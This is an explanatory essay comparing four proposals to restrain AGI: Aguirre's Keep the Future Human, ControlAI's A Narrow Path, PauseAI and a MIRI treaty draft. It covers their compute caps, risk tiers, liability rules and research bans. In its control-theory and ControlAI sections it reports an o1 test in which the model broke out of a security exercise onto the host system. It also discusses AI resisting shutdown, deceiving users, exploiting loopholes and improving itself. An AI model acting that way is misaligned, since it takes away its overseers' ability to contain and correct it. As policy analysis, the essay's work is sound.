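# Keep the Future Human, A Narrow Path, PauseAI and MIRI: four proposals to restrain AGI compared

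## What do the four proposals ask for, and why?

Four plans from 2024 and 2025 ask governments to stop AI developers from building systems that people could not control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology), published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause on training the most powerful models. In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about advanced AI, drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

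### Compute and the terms that go with it

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. Its behavior comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. In training, a program scores the network's output, makes small changes to the weights to raise the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Both use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed.

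*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), the first version of Aguirre's essay, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre later estimated that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. For inference, the useful measure is speed. GPT-4 originally needed about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so keeping up with human thought, at roughly seven tokens a second, took about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Models that reason at length before answering need far more. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 would need something like 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss much of what makes such systems capable.

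Compute appeals to people who want to restrain AI because regulators can control chips more easily than software, which can be copied and sent across borders at almost no cost. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and that only a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training takes thousands of these specialized chips, which makes a project hard to hide. But limiting compute is a crude way to limit risk, because compute is a proxy for capability, capability is a proxy for risk, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that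 a given capability requires.

The proposals are meant to prevent AGI, which Aguirre takes to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence and can do essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts. No single person meets that standard. Scher and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI, at human level across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans at practically every cognitive task. As a minimum, Aguirre suggests imagining many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, with enormous memory and excellent coordination.

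### The four proposals

In the November 2023 version, Aguirre wrote about "superhuman general-purpose AI" rather than AGI, because he expected capability to climb steadily and saw no need for a distinct breakthrough. He asked for an indefinite hard limit on training compute and a bound on running speed, and set his "Gate" slightly beyond the best systems of the time. By March 2025 he had organized the argument around autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the plan had four parts: reporting of compute, caps on it, heavier legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that tighten as capability grows. He writes for a general reader. In *Acknowledgements*, Aguirre (2025) describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the Future of Life Institute's official position but not a statement of it.

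Keep the Future Human centrally argues that AGI would take power from the companies and governments racing to build it, although they expect to gain power. Developers can reward a system for acting as if it cared about people, but they have no method for making it care. A capable system with almost any goal also has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Even if the machines stay obedient, chief executives and generals would have to hand over decisions once their rivals let AGI make them faster and better. Eventually people would only approve whatever the machine recommends. AGI would also be better than people at designing its own successors, and competition would push its owners to let it. On this view, a race between the United States and China decides only which government loses control first.

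Aguirre returned to the thesis in a second essay, *Control Inversion*, and came away "more convinced than ever", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025*. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, wrote in *Import AI 435* that the essay touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

Aguirre instead wants "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties or whose behavior stays within guaranteed limits. He thinks human scientists using such tools could deliver much of what people hope to get from AGI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He concedes that cures for some diseases would arrive later. But society could still build AGI after waiting, and might not be able to reverse a decision to rush.

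Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, wrote for policymakers. (Andrea Miotti founded and directs ControlAI; the other two names are forum handles.) They take the risk of extinction as their starting assumption and ask what response would actually solve the problem for at least 20 years, while leaving a stable world in which countries coordinate and none imposes the answer on the rest. Their answer has three phases:

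- Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should create immediately, strong enough to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions, so that geopolitical rivalry or a rogue developer does not undo the first phase.
- Phase 2, Flourishing, uses the time gained to build a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and AI that is safe by design.

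This approach has the merit of working backwards from what would be sufficient. Miotti and colleagues report that they looked for another plan that dealt with the whole problem and found none. But their promise of 20 years depends on "correct execution", a phrase they attach to both of the first two phases. A reader who rejects their opening assumption also has little reason to accept the rest of their argument.

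PauseAI makes a simpler demand, that nobody train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It calls on individual countries, above all the United States, to start now. But it accepts that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it wants a treaty signed by every UN member state. The pause has no end date, because PauseAI accepts that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Solving alignment would not be enough to end the pause, because PauseAI considers even a safe superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control. PauseAI chose GPT-4 as the limit at an earlier stage of the technology, and developers have since gone well past it.

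The MIRI team has the bleakest starting point. Scher and colleagues open with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by their MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. The team's own claim is a little more careful: AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity would "plausibly" lead to extinction. Their reasons are mostly technical. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more that nobody can interpret with any confidence, so nobody can give a model a particular goal by hand or predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Present models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The team sees little reason to expect companies that fail at these easier problems to succeed at a harder one that allows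 no second attempt.

Scher and colleagues do not need the reader to accept the book, though. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. They argue that a 10% chance is already intolerable, given that governments impose strict precautions on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The survey measures opinion, and nobody has a track record at forecasting human extinction, but the argument works for anyone whose own estimate is more than negligible. They offer the proposal to governance researchers and officials as an end goal for when leaders want one, and they acknowledge its drawbacks, which are lost benefits, giving up the American lead, costs to industry and some added risk of authoritarian abuse.

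### Common ground

The four groups agree that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, that competition will produce it anyway unless governments intervene, and that governments must do so before anyone builds it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives this school's reason for acting that early: once someone activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment, people can never regain control of it or change its goals. Ordinary regulation corrects an industry's mistakes after they happen, which is little use if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

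All four proposals would allow some kinds of AI. PauseAI exempts narrow systems such as those that help diagnose cancer, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep today's applications running. The proposals differ more in their reasons for restraining AGI. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre is very concerned about mass replacement of workers and the concentration of power, and he would oppose AGI even if it obeyed its owners. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because AI could escape human control, and they present its effect on unemployment or misuse as a bonus that might win over other supporters.

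In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own plan and more reliant on prohibition. Under it, all frontier development would go through a single international body, and there would be categorical bans where he prefers graduated restrictions. He writes that he would also endorse that plan, but expects it to take even more political will and coordination than his own. MIRI lists his essay among the proposals to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

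Two public statements bring the four proposals' shared demand to a much wider group of people. The Future of Life Institute organized the first in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These two conditions, safety and public consent, are close to PauseAI's. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories.

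The second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out in March with nearly the same clause on superintelligence. It also calls for a ban on AI designed to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. Its signatories are 313 organizations and 908 individuals, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The organizers published it with a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll is better evidence of unease than of settled support for a law, because it is the campaign's own and most respondents have seldom had to think about the subject. Signing either text does not commit anyone to a compute cap, a treaty or any of the four plans.

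### Would superhuman AI be uncontrollable?

The best-known challenge to the shared premise came a month after Aguirre's essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while remaining under human control. They argue that if AI's effects arrive gradually over decades, existing institutions have time to keep people in charge. In slides based on the paper and sharing its title, Narayanan separates the invention of a capability from the development of products that use it, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test results do not show whether a product is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the concept that all four proposals target, calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually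 conceptualized". To address catastrophic risk, they propose resilience, the capacity to absorb failures and recover from them.

Aguirre's essay predates the paper but addresses several of its points. He agrees that intelligence has many dimensions and that there is no single "human level". But he thinks this would not keep humans in control, because a system with uneven abilities could still outperform whole institutions at most of the things that confer power. He also argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in the way that matters. A toaster that does something unwanted has malfunctioned, whereas an AI system is grown without its developers designing its inner workings, and is unpredictable by nature.

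Aguirre supports his claim that control is impossible with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. It holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many controls as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. People plainly fall short of that with a superintelligence, but they also fall short of it with large companies, which they manage by putting the right staff in place and following the work in outline. Aguirre anticipates this objection and asks how long a chief executive would stay in charge if everyone else in the firm worked 100 times faster. He also answers the plan, popular among AI companies, to use each generation of AI to align the next. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into writing instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but the company would serve the fern only as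 far as its leadership happened to care about ferns.

These analogies show more convincingly that control would be difficult than that it would be impossible. Aguirre writes that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", but concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and that a carefully constructed system of a quite different kind might have provable safety properties. This concession does little to weaken the case for his policy, because if control is an unsolved problem and failure is permanent, there is already a case for waiting, which is all the other three groups ask for.

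*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as people's ability to set goals and achieve them, which they may lose even to AI far less capable than superintelligence. This supports Aguirre's account of executives and generals who gradually hand over their decisions. It also suggests that banning superintelligence might not be enough to keep people in control.

New models alone will not settle the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them converts, since their thesis never depended on models being weak. By the same reasoning, a strong model does not refute it. Automated AI research would be a harder test. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate this work, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.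 Slow adoption by hospitals and ministries would not delay this, because the laboratories would be using their own product. For the "normal technology" thesis to hold in this case, something inside the laboratories would have to slow the loop, such as the time experiments take or the supply of chips.

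## How much computing power would each allow?

Aguirre's cap on training compute is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose at MIRI. In Keep the Future Human, he starts the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had needed when he published in March 2025, and also caps running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

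PauseAI counts a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it has more than 10¹² parameters (also called weights), was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or has capabilities that its developers should expect to exceed GPT-4's.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a reply to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, would require a license to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and another to operate a data center above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. ControlAI repeats both figures in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for any government. Neither document caps the compute a licensed developer may use. ControlAI's absolute bans apply to capabilities, including superintelligence, and also cover models below the thresholds.

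| Proposal | Reporting, approval or license | Ban on training | Running speed and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Report above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Report above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| ControlAI | License above 10²⁵ FLOP | No fixed amount of compute; bans by capability | License for data centers above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| PauseAI | Approval above a set model size, for example 10⁹ parameters | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² parameters or GPT-4's capabilities, unless safety is guaranteed | No numerical limit |
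| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP; above 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models | No speed cap; monitoring of clusters above about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

The last figure in the table is the combined speed of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an illegal run would be very slow for an owner who stayed below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues need the separate limit on later training because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models. Governments cannot recall the copies, but they can stop people from improving the models much.

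### Why the numbers are so far apart

Aguirre's ceiling is meant to rule out superintelligence, while the MIRI team's is meant to keep new models below the 2025 frontier. Aguirre concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption, and he leaves AGI mainly to liability law and licensing. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. In a post explaining its figures, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The team admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP will be too little to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts.

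Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, don't settle the question. They describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as its training compute grows, and companies use them to predict the results of a large training run from small ones. But they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which are improving fast, and nobody can reliably infer from a model's prediction error whether it can do AI research or design a weapon.

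Existing legal thresholds are closer to Aguirre's figures. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. A reader of MIRI's post warned that regulators might dismiss a limit so far below their own, but guessed that the official thresholds had been chosen for political feasibility. MIRI's team replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

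Earlier treaty drafts were stricter still. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban above an agreed threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists that threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, and lists 10²³ for a separate treaty by Tolga Bilge. Bilge and Miotti, who founded ControlAI, both worked on *A Narrow Path*. ControlAI's current threshold is 10,000 times higher than Miotti's 2023 threshold, and it triggers a license requirement instead of a ban.

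### What counts toward the cap

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts all the computation in an output's "compute causal graph", meaning every computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes the computation used to produce the output, train the model and prepare its data. If an earlier model wrote some of that data, its training counts too, and so on back to a point where a person significantly changed the input. Trial models that people examined and threw away do not count.

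Aguirre's rule stops developers from getting around the cap by training each model on the output of the last, as they could if it applied only to single training runs. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and another 10²⁶ to generate synthetic training data, and the student then took 10²⁵ to learn from it. The student would customarily count as a 10²⁵ FLOP model, but Aguirre's rule adds the teacher's computation, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁷ FLOP and puts the student over the cap.

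The practical weakness is that developers train on text from the open web, where AI wrote an unknown share of the pages, and they could hardly trace each of those pages to the model that produced it. Aguirre would start with well-documented, good-faith quarterly estimates and tighten the standard over time until each output carried cryptographic proof.

Scher and colleagues use a narrower count, which covers the operations in any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks). Low-precision operations count in full. The count leaves out computing done by a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train another model, but inspectors would have to confirm that any run above 10²² FLOP used only approved techniques.

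### Why Aguirre also caps speed

A training cap does not limit how fast the finished model may run. Aguirre's speed cap applies to a whole system of connected networks and software, because many fast copies working together are one of the routes to runaway superintelligence. Under his definitions, copies that answer unrelated customers would be counted separately because none affects another's output, but copies that use one another's work would be counted together.

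Under Keep the Future Human, a cluster running at the speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. The reporting thresholds have the same ratio, so a cluster running at the speed threshold would also reach the training threshold in about four months. The speed threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s, and the speed cap to roughly 100,000.

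The speed cap would restrict some models much more than others. Aguirre estimates that it would let a model like GPT-4 run about 25,000 times faster than human thought, but would limit OpenAI's o3 to about human speed on abstract puzzles.

Keep the Future Human is ambiguous about what its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP covers. In the main text, Aguirre applies it to all the compute behind any output, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use only another 10²⁶ on a single answer, which would take less than 12 days at the maximum speed. In the appendixes, he describes it as a limit on training, which would let a model work on an answer for as long as its owner liked, provided it stayed within the speed limit. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions, and the first is a much stronger safeguard.

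### Two training runs under four regimes

OpenAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open model gpt-oss-120B. Keep the Future Human would not require a developer to report a run of this size, since reporting begins at twice that compute. A Narrow Path would not require a training license but would almost certainly require a licensed data center, because the largest unlicensed cluster, just below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would take 19 months to finish the run. PauseAI's compute limit would allow the run, but its capability test would probably block it, as models trained with this much compute already outperform GPT-4. The MIRI draft would make the run illegal anywhere in the coalition, since it uses five times the compute limit.

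A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger. Aguirre would require the developer to register it, but it would use only half of his cap. ControlAI would require a license, which the developer would get by presenting detailed plans for managing risk and for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous. The run is 50 times PauseAI's limit and could go ahead only if the developer could guarantee safety. It is 500 times MIRI's limit.

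Aguirre's compute rules alone would permit a training run that two of the other groups would forbid outright on today's evidence. His separate risk tiers might still stop it, because they depend on what the system can do.

### Would a fixed cap last?

Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap allows more capable systems every year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 98-fold in five years, and a legal run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match a run of nearly 10²⁹ FLOP with the original methods. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ FLOP, where his plan starts requiring reporting. He accepts that if the trend held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

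More recent estimates are worse for the cap. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, or 243-fold over five years. MIRI's post adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which averages don't show. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A comparable invention during a halt might come with little warning.

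If the threefold trend continued, it would weaken monitoring as well as the cap. To keep the same protection, Scher and colleagues would have to cut the largest unmonitored cluster to a third of its size each year, taking it from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Aguirre has the same problem with hardware. The cost of a given amount of computing performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so his rules would apply to ever smaller clusters.

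It is unclear from public figures whether a developer has already passed 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some models because companies release so little data. Developers would not be held back by hardware, since 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would finish such a run in under eight months, and 500,000 would finish it in under seven weeks. A model would also reach the cap sooner under Aguirre's accounting than under the usual count, because he includes the computation used for teacher models and synthetic data. A government adopting his plan in late 2026 could not assume that every existing system was still below the starting cap, as was the case in March 2025.

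The power to change a computing limit therefore matters as much as the limit itself. In Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it for systems with something like provable safety. ControlAI gives this power to an AI safety board. The head of the MIRI draft's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Miotti and Wasil wanted a review at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite two other researchers who suggest one every couple of months.

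A cap would be harder to lower than to set. If training efficiency tripled every year, an agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually to keep AI capabilities from rising under it, and each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before. This is the best argument for the MIRI team's most controversial addition, a ban on research into better training methods, which is meant to slow those efficiency gains. PauseAI suggests something similar for the long term, including limits on publishing training algorithms and on making more powerful chips.

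### Efficient models and longer reasoning

A commenter on MIRI's post takes the efficiency argument further, and thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in 27 hours. No government could enforce a cap that low, and the commenter advised building a plan that doesn't require one. Nobody has shown that so little compute would be enough. But the MIRI team concedes that its agreement would fail if a new approach to AI needed far less compute than deep learning, and PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. ControlAI has the most direct answer on paper, since its capability bans apply to models of any size, but a regulator would still have to find a small model and discover what it could do.

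Longer reasoning is a more immediate problem because a training cap does not limit it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge it as an early sign that their approach might weaken. They chose to leave existing chips and models in use because they did not think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to justify stricter limits. If governments waited until a trained model could cause a catastrophe just by running, they would have to control inference too, which the team describes as more invasive. The team therefore proposes stopping early, but this solution becomes less effective as models improve, because a later halt would leave stronger models in use.

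Aguirre's speed cap deals with longer reasoning more directly than anything in the other three plans. ControlAI's data-center license would bring large-scale inference under supervision but set no maximum. PauseAI would have an agency approve each deployment and would consider limiting the publication of techniques that get more out of existing models.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A law could also limit the model itself instead of the compute used to train it. MIRI would prefer this if a model's capabilities could be known before training. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 10 equally likely tokens.

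Unlike Aguirre's cap on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm lets a model learn more from the same compute, the model's predictions improve and its perplexity falls. But its final perplexity is known only after training. Scaling laws can forecast it, because perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error they track, though the forecast may be wrong if algorithms or data change.

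Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became far more capable.

A FLOP count would include that extra training, because both Aguirre and the MIRI team count reinforcement learning in their totals. But it would not detect a better algorithm, as perplexity would. Perplexity therefore makes more sense as a second test alongside a compute cap than as a replacement for one. A developer could still evade both by letting a finished model reason for longer, unless the law also limited how fast or how long the model could run.

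## What would be banned, what licensed, and who could still build powerful AI?

A compute limit applies equally to dangerous and harmless models of the same size, so each plan adds rules about what a system can do or who may build it. Aguirre's rules are the most finely graded. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, a system's risk tier depends on how many of three properties it is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

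A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step, real-world tasks without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system has to match them across a broad range. By these tests, GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

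| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, plus independent audits |
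| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that limit on risk, plus required safeguards |
| RT-4 | Over either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument by the developer, checked by others, that a system is acceptably safe. Authorities would have to approve one for each RT-2 or RT-3 system in every country where people can use it. The safeguards for RT-3 include alignment with human values and a killswitch that nobody can remove. Aguirre would not exempt models whose weights anyone can download, though it is hard to see how they could have such a killswitch. Since he thinks nobody can yet guarantee control of an RT-3 system, the license requirement amounts to a ban until a developer can.

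Counting properties is a crude way to measure danger. MuZero, a DeepMind program that teaches itself games, is strong in generality and intelligence on Aguirre's own list, so it falls in RT-2 and is subject to that tier's audits. An expert virology system that only answers questions would fall in RT-1, a lower tier. Aguirre recognizes that the count can rate a dangerous system too low, and suggests moving especially risky uses up a tier.

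### Liability first, licenses later

Licensing takes years to set up. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, and most AI companies opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that Aguirre considers quite mild. He therefore starts with liability in Keep the Future Human. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could increase that liability at once without first writing detailed technical standards.

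Aguirre wants strict liability for systems strong in all three properties, so that a company would pay for harm however careful it was. American law already applies this standard to people who transport explosives or keep wild animals. Ordinarily, a victim has to show that a particular company was at fault, which is difficult when several firms contributed to a system that none of them understands. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that anyone who built or hosted the system could be held liable for all of the harm, and they would settle the shares among themselves. End users would be exempt.

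Fines may do little to deter companies this rich, so executives and board members would also be personally liable, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This liability would cover only gross negligence or willful misconduct, so an executive who followed a careful process would owe nothing, even if the company had to pay.

A safe harbor returns a developer to ordinary fault-based liability. To claim one, the developer must show that its system is weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow, passive, or safe and controllable, and an agency or accredited auditor must approve the safety case. Small models also qualify if a credible estimate puts their compute below a threshold at least ten times lower than the compute caps. This is the weakest safe harbor, because better algorithms could produce a small model that is highly capable, general and autonomous but still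 qualifies. The risk tiers would cover such a model, but they would take effect later.

The safe harbors and the lower tiers give "Tool AI" a legal meaning. In *Engineering the future*, the next chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says that a guarantee of control should consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as in other safety-critical industries. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can now prove such things only for short programs and simple properties. He would also let developers combine limited components with ordinary software to build a general, highly capable system in which people can follow what each part does. These composites would be a regulator's hardest cases, because every component might qualify as a tool even though the whole had all three properties.

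Liability has a more basic limit, because no company can pay out more than it owns and no one would be left to collect damages after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale harm. He wants the same law to let judges halt clearly dangerous work, and he expects regulation to take over from liability, with compliance then becoming the safe harbor.

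### ControlAI's four prohibitions

ControlAI relies more on outright bans. It would prohibit superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, AI that can escape its environment, and "unbounded" AI, meaning systems for which there is no robust argument that they won't use dangerous capabilities. A regulator could revoke an offender's licenses, delete its systems and seek criminal charges. Besides the licenses for large training runs and data centers, ControlAI would require one for firms that build applications on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application adds no significant capability.

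In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti says these two bans protect the rest because an AI that can improve itself or leave its environment can undo any other limit. His example of escape comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. One computer security exercise was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model got into the system that hosted the exercise, started a new copy and solved that instead. It stayed on OpenAI's servers but crossed a boundary that its testers had set.

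The ban on unbounded AI is modelled on engineering, where a designer calculates how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. A developer can already make a similar prediction about a program that only reads cancer scans. Miotti thinks this is possible for general systems too, but says nobody has done it, so a strict reading of the ban would cover every existing general-purpose model. But he asks only for evidence about specific dangers, such as proof that a model has learned no chemistry and so can't help with chemical weapons. How much the ban forbids would depend on how much evidence the regulator demanded.

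The self-improvement ban caused more argument. On a forum where ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*, one reader wanted to drop the ban because it would address few extra threats and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. One of the plan's writers replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimization rather than write by hand, so it leaves most software alone. The reader asked whether that definition would include nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, and called the ban "still fairly onerous" if so.

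The definition would include every modern language model, since developers train them all by optimization. Found systems are a small part of all software but nearly all of the AI that anyone is worried about, so the definition does little to narrow the ban. The ban's scope depends more on what counts as "improving". Miotti would stop GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5, but would allow AI to transcribe a developers' meeting or help design chips, and would leave cases in between to the courts. He said in the same interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. A ban with that meaning would now disrupt ordinary work at every leading laboratory, but it would also target the feedback loop that all four groups fear most.

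### Restrictions on research

The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues want, to keep better algorithms from defeating their limit on compute, cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or get around the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
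- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would classify each research topic as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under government monitoring. For banned research, governments would have to outlaw the work itself and its funding, teaching and publication, with penalties severe enough to deter people. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

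Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, would stay legal provided it did not advance general cognitive ability. The international body could also approve training above the usual ban threshold for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations. But the boundary would be hard to draw, because "scientific discovery" is on the list of exempt applications, and a system good at scientific discovery in general would be close to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

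The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. Its best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case. An AI research ban would raise the same question in a field where much of the knowledge is already public. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend theirs only on the grounds that they are necessary.

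To train a model beyond PauseAI's limits, a developer would have to guarantee safety, accept oversight during training, and then pass independent tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone, and does not specify what would count as a guarantee. Developers would also be liable for crimes that other people commit with their models. Unlike Aguirre's strict liability, this liability would have no exception for weak or narrow systems.

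### One assistant under four sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that runs a small firm's accounts, correspondence and software at expert level, without a person approving each step. Training the company's new model took less compute than the cap in Keep the Future Human, but more than the thresholds in the other three proposals.

Aguirre would put the product in RT-3. Until licensing was in place, the company could sell it but would risk having to pay for any harm it did. The company could keep it out of RT-3 by making it less capable, confining it to accounting, or making it wait for human approval. An easily removed approval setting would not be enough, because a system counts as passive only if it remains so "even under modest modification".

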